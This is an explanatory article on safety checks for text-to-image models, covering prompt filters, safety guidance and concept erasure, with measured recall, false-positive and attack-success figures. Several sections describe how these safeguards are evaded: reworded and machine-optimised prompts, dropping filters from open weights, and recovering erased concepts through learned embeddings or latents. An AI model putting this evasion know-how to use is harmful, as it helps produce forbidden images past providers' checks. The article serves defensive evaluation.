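# Where to Put Safety Checks in a Text-to-Image System

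## How a text-to-image system works and where a check can go

A text-to-image system takes a written description, or prompt, and produces a matching picture. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the first modern one in 2015, which made pictures 32 pixels on a side. By 2022, the best systems, including OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, were approaching photographic quality. Image generation is now an ordinary feature of chat assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products generate 4 billion images a week.

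The companies that run these systems forbid some kinds of images, such as sexual images, gore, hateful symbols and convincing fakes of real people. A violating image is one that breaks the provider's content policy. To keep violating images from users, a provider can place a check at any of four points: when the request arrives, inside the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it draws), while the image is forming, and when the image is finished. Each point offers different material to work with because of how the system makes images.

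### From typed words to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) set out the design that most text-to-image models follow. The design consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder.

Suppose someone types "a lighthouse in a storm". The text encoder turns the phrase into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, that represent its meaning in numbers. The rest of the system works from these vectors, not the typed text.

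The system generates the picture in a compressed form called the latent. Before training the image model, developers train two networks, an encoder that shrinks a photograph to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that turns such a grid back into a photograph. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with 64 times fewer positions to compute over. The compression loses little, because most of the data in a digital image records detail that people cannot perceive.

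The denoiser learns from captioned images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They take the latent $z_0$ of a training image and mix random noise into it. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, a paper on detecting unsafe images partway through generation, give the standard formula:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the image remains at high $t$. The denoiser takes the noisy latent, $t$ and the caption's vectors, and estimates $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate.

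To make a new picture, the system runs this process backwards. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a portion of it, and repeats with the slightly cleaner grid, often for about 50 rounds. The words enter at every round through cross-attention, in which each position in the grid draws on the word vectors most relevant to it. After the last round, the decoder converts the grid to pixels in a single pass, producing the picture of the lighthouse.

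Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The prompt alone does not determine what the image will show, so a check that reads only the prompt would make mistakes even if it interpreted every word correctly.

The early rounds determine more of the image's content than the later ones. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that if someone changes the prompt partway through, the finished image still largely keeps the features that the early rounds gave it. Wukong, a detector for diffusion models, is based on this observation.

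### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser used as trained tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). An earlier method used a separate image classifier to push the picture towards the requested content, which required training an extra network on noisy images. Ho and Salimans got a similar effect from the denoiser alone. They trained models to generate pictures from a class label, such as a breed of dog, and replaced the label with an empty marker, $\varnothing$, in randomly chosen training examples. One network therefore learned to predict noise with and without a label. The same method works with a text prompt in place of the label.

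At each round of generation the system asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. In the form that *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

where $c$ stands for the prompt and $s$ for the guidance strength. In words: take the prediction without the prompt, then add $s$ times the change that the prompt makes. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing with $w = s - 1$.) At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the result is the plain prediction with the prompt. Above 1 the system overshoots. If one number in the grid is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a strength of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The price is variety: as *Generative Models* (2026) notes,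 strong guidance makes the pictures fit the prompt better and resemble one another more.

The term in square brackets is useful for safety because it gives the direction in which a phrase moves the picture. Replacing $c$ with a description of forbidden content and reversing the sign moves the picture away from that content. Safety guidance does this during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen concept, and some erasure methods use the reversed direction as a training target.

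### Image generation inside a chat model

A chat assistant may rewrite a user's request before sending it to the image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, expanded vague requests into detailed prompts. A check can therefore run on the original request, the rewritten prompt or both. Rewriting can also be a safeguard, for example by removing a public figure's name, although OpenAI found that it sometimes changed the meaning or added people to scenes that had none.

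Later systems merged the two models. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, in contrast to DALL·E's diffusion. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, so safeguards that rely on rounds of denoising do not transfer directly to it. Newer systems also do more before drawing. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a request, and OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. That safeguard acts on the request but is part of the model's weights, so the first two points are harder to separate in a chat model than in a plain diffusion model.

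Users of chat assistants can also upload pictures. A user may combine an ordinary holiday photo with an ordinary-sounding instruction to request an edit that violates policy, and the violation isn't apparent from either one alone.

### Filtering the training data

Before training a model, developers can remove unwanted pictures from the training set. A model trained on little pornography has fewer examples from which to learn to produce it. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists this among the main strategies for safe image generation, along with fine-tuning, guidance during generation and filtering of finished images. Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on filtered data.

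Filtering the training data limits what a model learns, but it is imprecise, and later checks are still needed. Training sets contain billions of images from the web, and *VisualErase* (2026) points out that exhaustive filtering remains difficult at that scale, so models still learn to produce explicit content. If the filter misses something, fixing it means retraining the model, at a cost that *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls prohibitive. Removing data can also make the model worse at unrelated subjects. OpenAI found that women appeared disproportionately in the sexual images its filters removed, so strict filtering made the model less likely to generate women at all. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the most serious material.

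### What exists at each of the four points

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), a paper on detection during generation, treats detection as predicting whether the output image will contain forbidden content. The same prediction can be based on the prompt, the model's internal signals or the image itself. This framing helps compare checks at those three points. Changing the model's weights is different because it doesn't involve a prediction about anyone's request.

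A prompt filter reads the request and blocks or rewrites it before any image exists. It has the user's words and, in a chat product, the earlier conversation and any uploaded pictures, so it has the best evidence of what the user wants. Blocking a request at this stage also saves the computation needed to generate an image. However, the filter can't see the image, and a prompt flagged as unsafe can still yield a safe one. This caused a problem when OpenAI built an image classifier for DALL·E 3. The team first labelled its training images by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt as unsafe, and the wrong labels harmed the classifier enough that the team had to clean the data.

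Concept erasure changes the model before anyone sends a request. The developer has the model and a list of concepts to remove, and has to guess which phrasings and related ideas will matter. The change applies to everyone, so a medical illustrator and someone seeking pornography get the same altered model. But because the safeguard is part of the model, no extra program has to run when someone generates an image.

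While the image is forming, the system holds a partly denoised latent, the prompt's vectors and, with classifier-free guidance, two predictions, one made with the prompt and one without. A safeguard can use these to steer the image, as safety guidance does, or to stop generation. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the denoiser's internal activity with and without the prompt at rounds 5, 10 and 15 of 50. Its detector decides once, after round 15, so blocking a request saves the other 35 rounds. Half-formed images are noisy, and Yang and colleagues report that classifiers designed for finished images do little better than random guessing on them, so a detector at this stage needs its own training. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents the model from another company normally does not have.

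An image classifier checks the finished picture and determines whether the user sees it. By then the provider has paid for the whole generation, but the classifier checks exactly what the user would receive, regardless of the prompt's wording. It cannot determine from the picture alone whether a realistic face belongs to a private person who never agreed to the picture. For policies that depend on consent or intent, the classifier also needs the request.

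### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 requests reach a system that has a prompt filter and an image classifier. Of these, 900 are harmless and 100 are deliberate attempts to get a violating image.

The prompt filter blocks 80 of the 100 attempts, so its recall, the share of violating requests it catches, is 80%. It also blocks 18 of the 900 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 2%. For the remaining 20 attempts, the model draws 8 innocent images and 12 violating ones. The image classifier catches 9 of those 12, a recall of 75%, and the other 3 reach the user. The attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that end with the user seeing a violating image, is therefore 3%. The classifier also blocks 9 of the images made for harmless requests. Together the two checks block 27 of the 900 harmless requests, so the over-refusal rate, which counts refusals by either check, is 3%.

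Of the two recall figures, one is computed over requests and the other over images. Published figures differ in the same way. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 computes recall over generated images that a grader judged violating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) sorts the results of hostile prompts into safe images, blocked images and unsafe images shown. The share of unsafe images shown is an attack success rate. Both cards warn that the prompts were designed to provoke violations and do not resemble normal traffic.

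That warning greatly affects how to interpret a false-positive rate. If 1 in 1,000 requests is violating instead of 1 in 10, the same prompt filter run on a million requests blocks 800 violating ones and 19,980 harmless ones. This means 96% of its blocks are mistakes, even though its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed.

Most checks output a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to block. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false positives, so a recall figure is nearly meaningless without the false positive rate. Li and colleagues compare detectors' recall after setting each threshold to block at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts, or 5%. This is a fair way to rank detectors, but 5% is a laboratory setting. At 4 billion images a week, nearly all of them presumably harmless, that rate would wrongly block about 200 million images a week.

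### Who is asking

Most users make harmless requests. The main risk for them is a needless refusal, but they may also get a policy-violating image they didn't ask for. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from prompts as bland as a description of someone enjoying a picnic. A prompt filter can't prevent this because the prompt itself is harmless.

Plain requests for forbidden content are the easiest to catch, because the prompt describes what the image would show. Any of the four safeguards has a fair chance of catching them, and the prompt filter uses the least computation. A test made up only of such requests will make the prompt filter look more effective than it is.

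A user may reword a request to avoid detection while still seeking the same picture. OpenAI's testers found early versions of DALL·E 3 vulnerable to innocent-looking wording, and the company concluded that input classifiers needed other layers behind them. Users can also keep trying. Attack success rates are usually measured per attempt, not per person, so a low rate can overstate the protection. At 3% per attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can suspend an account after the first few.

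The last user has the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Prompt filters and image classifiers are separate programs, so a user running the model on their own computer can leave them out. The effects of filtered training data and concept erasure are in the weights themselves, but the user can try to undo them by training the model further. *Patronus* (2025), which studies attackers with this "white-box" access, argues that neither external filters nor the usual changes to the model can withstand them.

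## Checking the request before an image is made

Prompt filters range from a simple word search to a language model used to infer what the user is trying to get. The more elaborate filters handle changes of wording better but take longer to run.

### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter searches the prompt for forbidden terms and blocks the request if it finds one. The search takes almost no time. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky prompts, includes a typical blocklist with 1,082 terms in 14 categories. Logos account for 440 of them, political figures for 202 and cartoon characters for 198, while most of the other categories, including weapons and bloody content, have about 20 terms each. Blocklists suit names, which are limited in number and usually have a standard spelling, but they can't include every way of describing a bloody scene. OpenAI used blocklists in several categories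 for DALL·E 3, including one for the names of living artists.

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues measured how rewording prompts affects a blocklist's accuracy. Half of their test prompts were safe and half unsafe, so a filter that passed everything would score 50%. The blocklist classified 80.5% of prompts correctly when they were written around the listed concepts, but only 54.9% after a language model replaced those concepts with synonyms. With a second set of concepts and a matching blocklist, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 48.2%. A score below 50% means the list blocked more safe prompts than unsafe ones. The blocklist matched strings of letters, so it could block a safe prompt if a forbidden word appeared inside a harmless one.

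### Trained text classifiers

A text classifier trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe scores the whole prompt. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can in principle pass a prompt about bridesmaid dresses in nude tones, which a blocklist containing "nude" would stop. The delay is short because the classifier needs one pass through a network far smaller than the image model.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial moderation services and two open-source filters with its own filter. The unsafe prompts in the table below are the sexual ones from I2P, a collection gathered from online communities. Many of these prompts avoid explicit words. The harmless prompts are captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

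| Filter | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 1.00% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.00% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.00% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.00% | 35.13% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 47.66% |
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 0.15% |

The commercial services passed nearly everything, harmful or not. General moderation tools look for offensive text, and many of these prompts are not offensive to read, which may be part of the reason. The open-source filters caught about three quarters of the unsafe prompts, but no provider could use a filter that blocks a third or half of ordinary photo captions. (GuardT2I is more elaborate than a plain classifier: it uses a language model to turn the text encoder's output back into readable text, and checks that.)

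### Latent Guard: a blocklist of meanings

An image model generates images from the vectors that its text encoder produces, so a filter can inspect those vectors instead of the typed words. If two phrasings lead the model to draw the same thing, their vectors probably have much in common, even when the words look different. The system has to compute the vectors anyway, so the filter can reuse them.

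Latent Guard, the filter that Liu and colleagues built, keeps the idea of a list but compares meanings instead of spellings. It takes the prompt's vectors and those of each forbidden concept, such as "murder". A small trained layer then computes one summary vector for the concept, $h_c$, and one for the prompt, $h_{p,c}$. The prompt's summary depends on the concept, because the layer gives most weight to related words. When it compares "a man gets killed" with "murder", the word "killed" counts for much more than "a" or "man". The filter passes the prompt only if

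$$D_{\cos}(h_c, h_{p,c}) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every concept } c \text{ on the list.}$$

Here $D_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. A single concept that comes too close is enough to block the request.

To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then write a harmless twin for each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves the unsafe prompt's summary towards the concept's and pushes the twin's away. In tests on prompts with synonyms, Latent Guard ranked a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one 91% of the time, compared with 61% when trained without the twins and 50% for guessing.

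Latent Guard did much better on the tests that the word list failed. It classified about 87% of prompts correctly when they stated the concept plainly and more than 82% when they used synonyms. The results were almost the same for 145 concepts absent from its training. The word list was still more accurate on plainly worded prompts about those new concepts, at 89.5% compared with 86.7% for Latent Guard.

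The check takes about a millisecond for 578 concepts, and about 35 milliseconds in the slowest set-up that Liu and colleagues tried, with lists of up to 3,000 concepts. A provider can also add a concept without retraining anything. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding a new US president's name after an election.

The filter depends on having the right list of concepts. On two outside collections of prompts, its accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1%, even though Liu and colleagues reset the threshold for each one. With only a tenth of the concepts on the list, accuracy fell to 54.8% and 56.1%. Because the filter compares the prompt with one concept at a time, it is also poorly suited to compositional harm, in which things that are harmless alone become harmful together.

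### SafeGuider: one vector for the whole prompt

Qi and colleagues check prompts without a list. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and they found that the vector at this marker contains information from all the words before it. When they plotted these vectors, ordinary prompts and attack prompts formed separate clusters.

SafeGuider's first step therefore runs only the end marker's vector, a list of 768 numbers, through a three-layer network that outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues assembled 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 attack prompts, trained the network on about 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the image model unchanged.

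If the prompt scores 0.5 or less, SafeGuider's second step looks for a safer version by deleting words. It removes each word in turn to see how much the score improves, then tries combinations of deletions, keeping the six best candidates at each stage. It looks for a version that scores at least 0.8 for safety and whose end-marker vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's. The image model then generates an image from the remaining words.

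The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six collections of attack prompts. Some prompts ask for forbidden content in innocent-looking language, and others contain machine-optimised text that makes little sense to a human reader. The classifier was trained on examples from two of the collections, META and MMA, but not from the other four, I2P, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The highest attack success rate in these tests was 5.48%, on the sexual prompts in I2P, and the rate on machine-optimised prompts never exceeded 1.12%. When Qi and colleagues tried SafeGuider with two other models, the rate on the I2P prompts was 5.37% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% with FLUX.1. Attackers with full access to both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SafeGuider got nude images from at most 1.84% of their prompts.

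"Attack success" here means that the first step failed to flag the prompt. These rates don't measure what users would see after the second step rewrites the flagged prompts. On the I2P prompts, the full system removed 83.33% of the nudity that an automatic detector found in the unprotected model's images. When Qi and colleagues sent every prompt through the second step, including those the classifier would have missed, the figure rose only to 83.72%. So most of the remaining nudity seems to come from prompts that SafeGuider had already rewritten. A provider that refused the flagged prompts instead of rewriting them would probably show fewer violating images.

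The very low false-positive rate is also questionable. The harmless training examples were captions of web photographs, while the attack examples were prompts written for image models, often with the names of artists and art websites. A network could tell many of them apart by style alone. The COCO captions used in the test are also photo captions, so they would not expose this weakness. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, trained a comparable classifier on matched pairs of prompts with similar content except for the forbidden concept. It detected 99.22% of their nudity prompts but also flagged 7.18% of COCO captions, compared with 0.15% for SafeGuider. The gap is consistent with SafeGuider relying on style, though the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

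The first step adds little time. In Qi and colleagues' timing table, generation without any check took 64.98 seconds per prompt, and the classifier added 0.04 seconds. (Their text gives a figure four seconds higher, which is hard to believe for a three-layer network.) The complete system, including the search for deletions, added 11.87 seconds.

### Language models that judge intent

A language model can assess the whole request against a written policy and reason about what the user is trying to get, which a similarity score cannot do.

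OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers an image generator built into the chat model. The chat model checks the request first and can decline to start the image tool. If it starts the tool, separate classifiers examine the request and can still block it.

OpenAI has since moved further towards language models. In April 2026, Images 2.0 used safety classifiers for the first check on a request. By September, Images 2.5 used language-model policy checks instead. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the content policy and the intent of a prompt, then checks the request. Images 2.5 also analyses uploaded pictures and instructions together.

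It is harder to say how well such models judge intent. OpenAI ran 500 real user prompts that were likely to produce public figures through the finished DALL·E 3 system. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, later parts of the system stopped another 29.0%, and 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. The rest, about a third, produced images without a public figure, so the 33.8% refusal rate isn't the share of harmful requests that ChatGPT caught. For Images 2.0, OpenAI reports that the prompt layer's recall is 77.2% in standard mode.

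There are few independent tests. Liu and colleagues asked a language model with 7 billion parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. It correctly labeled 74.7% of the prompts with plainly worded concepts and 76.4% of those with synonyms. It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, hundreds of times longer than Latent Guard. The model is very small by current standards, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what a provider could get today.

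*AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models as prompt writers, used GPT-5.2 to filter prompts. The model flagged 2 of 7,200, and human reviewers found both safe. When the same model checked the resulting images, it flagged none. The prompts apparently included nothing harmful, so the test shows a very low rate of false alarms but cannot measure recall, the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches.

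### Rewriting instead of refusing

Some users trigger a filter only because they phrased a request carelessly. A system can change the request and still give them a picture. DALL·E 3 did this with famous people, changing a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey to one for a professional basketball player as a jockey. Early versions still sometimes drew the celebrity, because the rest of the description suggested who it was.

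A lighter approach is to edit only the offending words. *SPOT* (2026) has a language model find the shortest unsafe passages in a prompt and propose a replacement for each. If the prompt is already fine, the model returns an empty list and the text stays unchanged. However, *SPOT* also instructs the model to replace passages with a "dark mood", even at the expense of the original atmosphere. Someone who wants a gloomy but harmless picture could get a more cheerful one.

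Nguyen and Patel's method leaves the words alone and edits the vectors. Their classifier outputs the probability that a prompt contains the forbidden concept. When that probability exceeds 0.5, the method calculates which small change to the vectors would raise it fastest, and moves them the opposite way:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \eta\,\frac{\lVert v_k\rVert}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\,g_k$$

Here $v_k$ stands for the prompt's vectors after $k$ adjustments and $g_k$ for the direction in which the probability rises, weighted towards the words most closely related to the concept. The fraction makes each step proportional to the size of the vectors, and $\eta$ sets the proportion. The method repeats the step until the probability is low enough or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. After a false alarm, the user gets an altered picture instead of a refusal, which is milder, but they may never learn why the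 picture came out differently.

A model that reasons before drawing can also redirect a request while it reasons. OpenAI gave Images 2.0 the same hostile prompts with and without thinking mode. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the images violated policy without thinking mode, compared with 6.7% with it. This is the best published evidence that rewriting can prevent harm on a large commercial system, although OpenAI ran the test itself and didn't report in the system card how often thinking mode also softened harmless requests.

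Rewriting can distort a harmless prompt. An early version of OpenAI's rewriting step added a middle-aged man and a young woman to a prompt about tiny potato kings ruling a land of potatoes. Better rewriting also takes longer. In OpenAI's tests, using a second language model to revise the first one's prompts raised the score for following the guidelines from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. The company launched DALL·E 3 without the second model, citing latency as one reason.

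### When the words and the picture disagree

These filters all judge the prompt before the image exists, and a harmless prompt can produce a harmful image. OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 uses the term "visual synonyms" for innocent words whose picture looks like forbidden content. Its example is "red liquid", which can refer to paint or wine but in some scenes looks like blood. An early version of the model also sometimes produced a recognisable real person when asked for "a famous pop-star". A list of blocked names would not catch that prompt because it contains no name.

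A text filter can also flag a prompt that produces a harmless image. OpenAI's first attempt at a classifier for sexual images gives an idea of how often this happens, because it was trained on labels from a text filter. The team then relabelled the images using a tool that scored the pictures themselves, with a cut-off chosen after checking 1,024 of them by hand. On one test set, the classifier's false-positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of sexual images it caught barely changed, from 87.6% to 87.4%. On images from early users, the share it caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. Wrong prompt labels had caused over 40% of the false alarms on the first set.

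The same mismatch affects how researchers score prompt filters. Qi and colleagues count every sexual prompt in I2P as an attack, but without SafeGuider, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced unsafe images for only 60.26% of them and FLUX.1 for 64.55%. Their scoring penalizes a filter for passing any of the remaining prompts, even though the resulting images would be safe. A filter trained on such labels also learns to block prompts that would have produced safe images.

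Better language understanding can't remove this error completely, because the starting noise is random and the same prompt can produce different images. Suppose a prompt gives a violating image 3 times out of 10. Even a filter with this exact figure would have to either block all ten requests and lose seven harmless images, or pass them all and let three violating ones through. Only a check with access to the forming or finished image can tell the harmless images from the violating ones.

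### Why check this early

The strongest argument for a prompt filter is how little computing time it needs. The fastest filters add milliseconds to a process that takes seconds or longer, so even one with mediocre recall can save more time than it adds by blocking harmful requests before generation, provided that it blocks few harmless ones.

A prompt filter is the only check on an individual request that can act before the system starts to make an image. This is very important for sexual images of children, which are a crime to make in many countries even if nobody sees them. For most other content, a later check can prevent harm nearly as well by deleting the image.

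Some violations can be detected from the request but not from the picture. OpenAI had DALL·E 3 refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. It is hard to tell from a finished painting of a cat whether the user named an artist or just asked for bold colours, but the prompt makes it obvious. Similarly, an edited photograph of a colleague may not show that it was meant to humiliate them, but the user may have said so in the request. Catching these violations depends on people saying what they want, so checking the request helps most with users who are careless or open about their aims and least with those trying to get round the rules.

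Finally, a provider can update a prompt filter quickly. When a new public figure or hateful slogan appears, the provider can add it to a blocklist or to Latent Guard's list of concepts without changing the image model.

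## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Concept erasure adjusts an image model's weights so that the model stops drawing a concept such as nudity or a painter's style. A prompt filter doesn't change the model, so the model still draws whatever the filter lets through.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: training away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the concept's name and no training images. They wanted a model that makes an image less often the more clearly the image shows the concept:

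$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $c$ the concept, $\theta^*$ the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. When $c$ is nudity, dividing by $P(c \mid x)$ makes pictures of nudity rarer relative to pictures of lighthouses.

A denoiser doesn't output the probability of a whole image, but its noise predictions show which way to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c \mid x)$ in terms of how probable the image is with the prompt and without it, and the denoiser can make both of those predictions. The result is a training target:

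$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

The term in square brackets is the direction that classifier-free guidance uses, with a minus sign in front of it. Training repeats four steps 1,000 times:

1. The model in training starts to generate an image from the concept's name and stops partway.
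2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that half-formed image twice, with the name and without it.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The training step adjusts the new weights to bring the model's own prediction for the name closer to the target.

In the earlier guidance example, one number in the grid was 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.20, a guidance strength of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 from the original model, so typing the concept's name now pushes the picture away from the concept.

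The developer also chooses which weights to train. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser. It removes Van Gogh's style when his name is in the prompt and mostly preserves other painters' styles. The ESD-u version trains everything except cross-attention and weakens the concept regardless of the prompt. This is useful for removing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images contain no reference to it.

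The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts from the 4,703 prompts in I2P, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI trained on filtered data for 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417. For artistic styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from a particular artist. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12.

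### Unified Concept Editing: giving a word a new meaning

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly in under a minute, without a training loop.

Each cross-attention layer contains two matrices that convert a word's vector $c$ into a form the denoiser can use. One produces a key, which helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect, and the other produces a value, which determines what the word adds there. UCE replaces each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the $W$ that minimises

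$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase and $P$ the list to preserve. The first sum is small when every erased concept produces its new output $v_i^*$, and the second is small when the preserved concepts produce the same output as before. To erase an artist, the developer sets $v_i^*$ to the old output for "art". For nudity, it is the output for an empty prompt. Because the expression is an ordinary least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

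$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE erased objects more effectively than ESD-u. For ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and French horns, an image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of the original model's pictures, 2.6% after erasure with UCE and 12.6% after erasure with ESD-u. UCE was less effective on nudity, removing 49% of the detected cases on I2P, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The paper that introduced ESD-u reported removing 83% with the same prompts and detector, so one method's results can differ considerably even between closely matched tests.

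A developer can also edit the text encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that an edited encoder also works in other image models that use the same encoder.

### MACE: one small adapter per concept

A provider may have hundreds of names and symbols to remove. UCE erased 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality. The model's FID, which measures how far a set of generated images differs from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 14.49 to 15.09. Erasing 500 artists raised it to 72.40, even though the edit explicitly preserved the other 500 artists in the test.

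MACE (mass concept erasure) is a 2024 method by Lu, Wang and colleagues, designed to erase long lists of concepts. It uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with little compute. An adapter leaves the original matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices are 4 wide, the adapter has 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

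MACE starts with a closed-form edit of cross-attention, much like UCE's. This edit targets traces of the concept that other words in the prompt can pick up because the text encoder mixes information between neighbouring words. MACE then trains a separate adapter to suppress each concept. Adding up 100 adapters would make them interfere with each other, so MACE finally uses least squares to fit a single set of matrices that reproduces each adapter's effect on its own concept.

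*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once. MACE requires a training run for each concept.

### Gone, or only unlinked from its name?

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests contradict this. The design of these methods also gives some reason to doubt such claims, especially for UCE, which changes only the matrices that translate words and leaves the layers that draw skin, fur and brushstrokes unchanged.

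*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points to a useful distinction from *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). An edited model may have lost the ability to draw a concept, or it may still have that ability but steer away from the concept. Ordinary prompts can't distinguish the two cases, since the concept is missing from the picture either way. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues therefore gave edited models visual context and intervened during generation.

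In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday things, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used an object detector to count how often each one reappeared when the input was text, learned embeddings (made-up "words" whose vectors come from reference pictures), or starting latents computed from an existing picture. The third method in the table, Receler, includes training against hostile prompts.

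| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Machine-optimised prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, no access to edited weights | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, full access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from a picture, no access to edited weights | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from a picture, full access | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

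The unedited model drew the object for 96.1% of ordinary prompts, so all three methods work reasonably well when someone just types the object's name. The embedding results are the best evidence in the table that the concept remains in the edited model. An embedding is tiny compared with a picture, so if it can make the edited model draw a convincing aeroplane, most of the detail must come from the weights.

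The latent results look worse, but they are weaker evidence that the model retains the erased concept. A latent computed from a photograph of an aeroplane already contains much of the aeroplane, and these tests used an empty prompt, so they did not test the link that the erasure had cut. A model might rebuild the photograph even if it retained little general information about aeroplanes. When the prompt named the erased object, the object still reappeared in more than half the images with full access. These results matter for any product that edits uploaded pictures, because its users supply an image as well as words.

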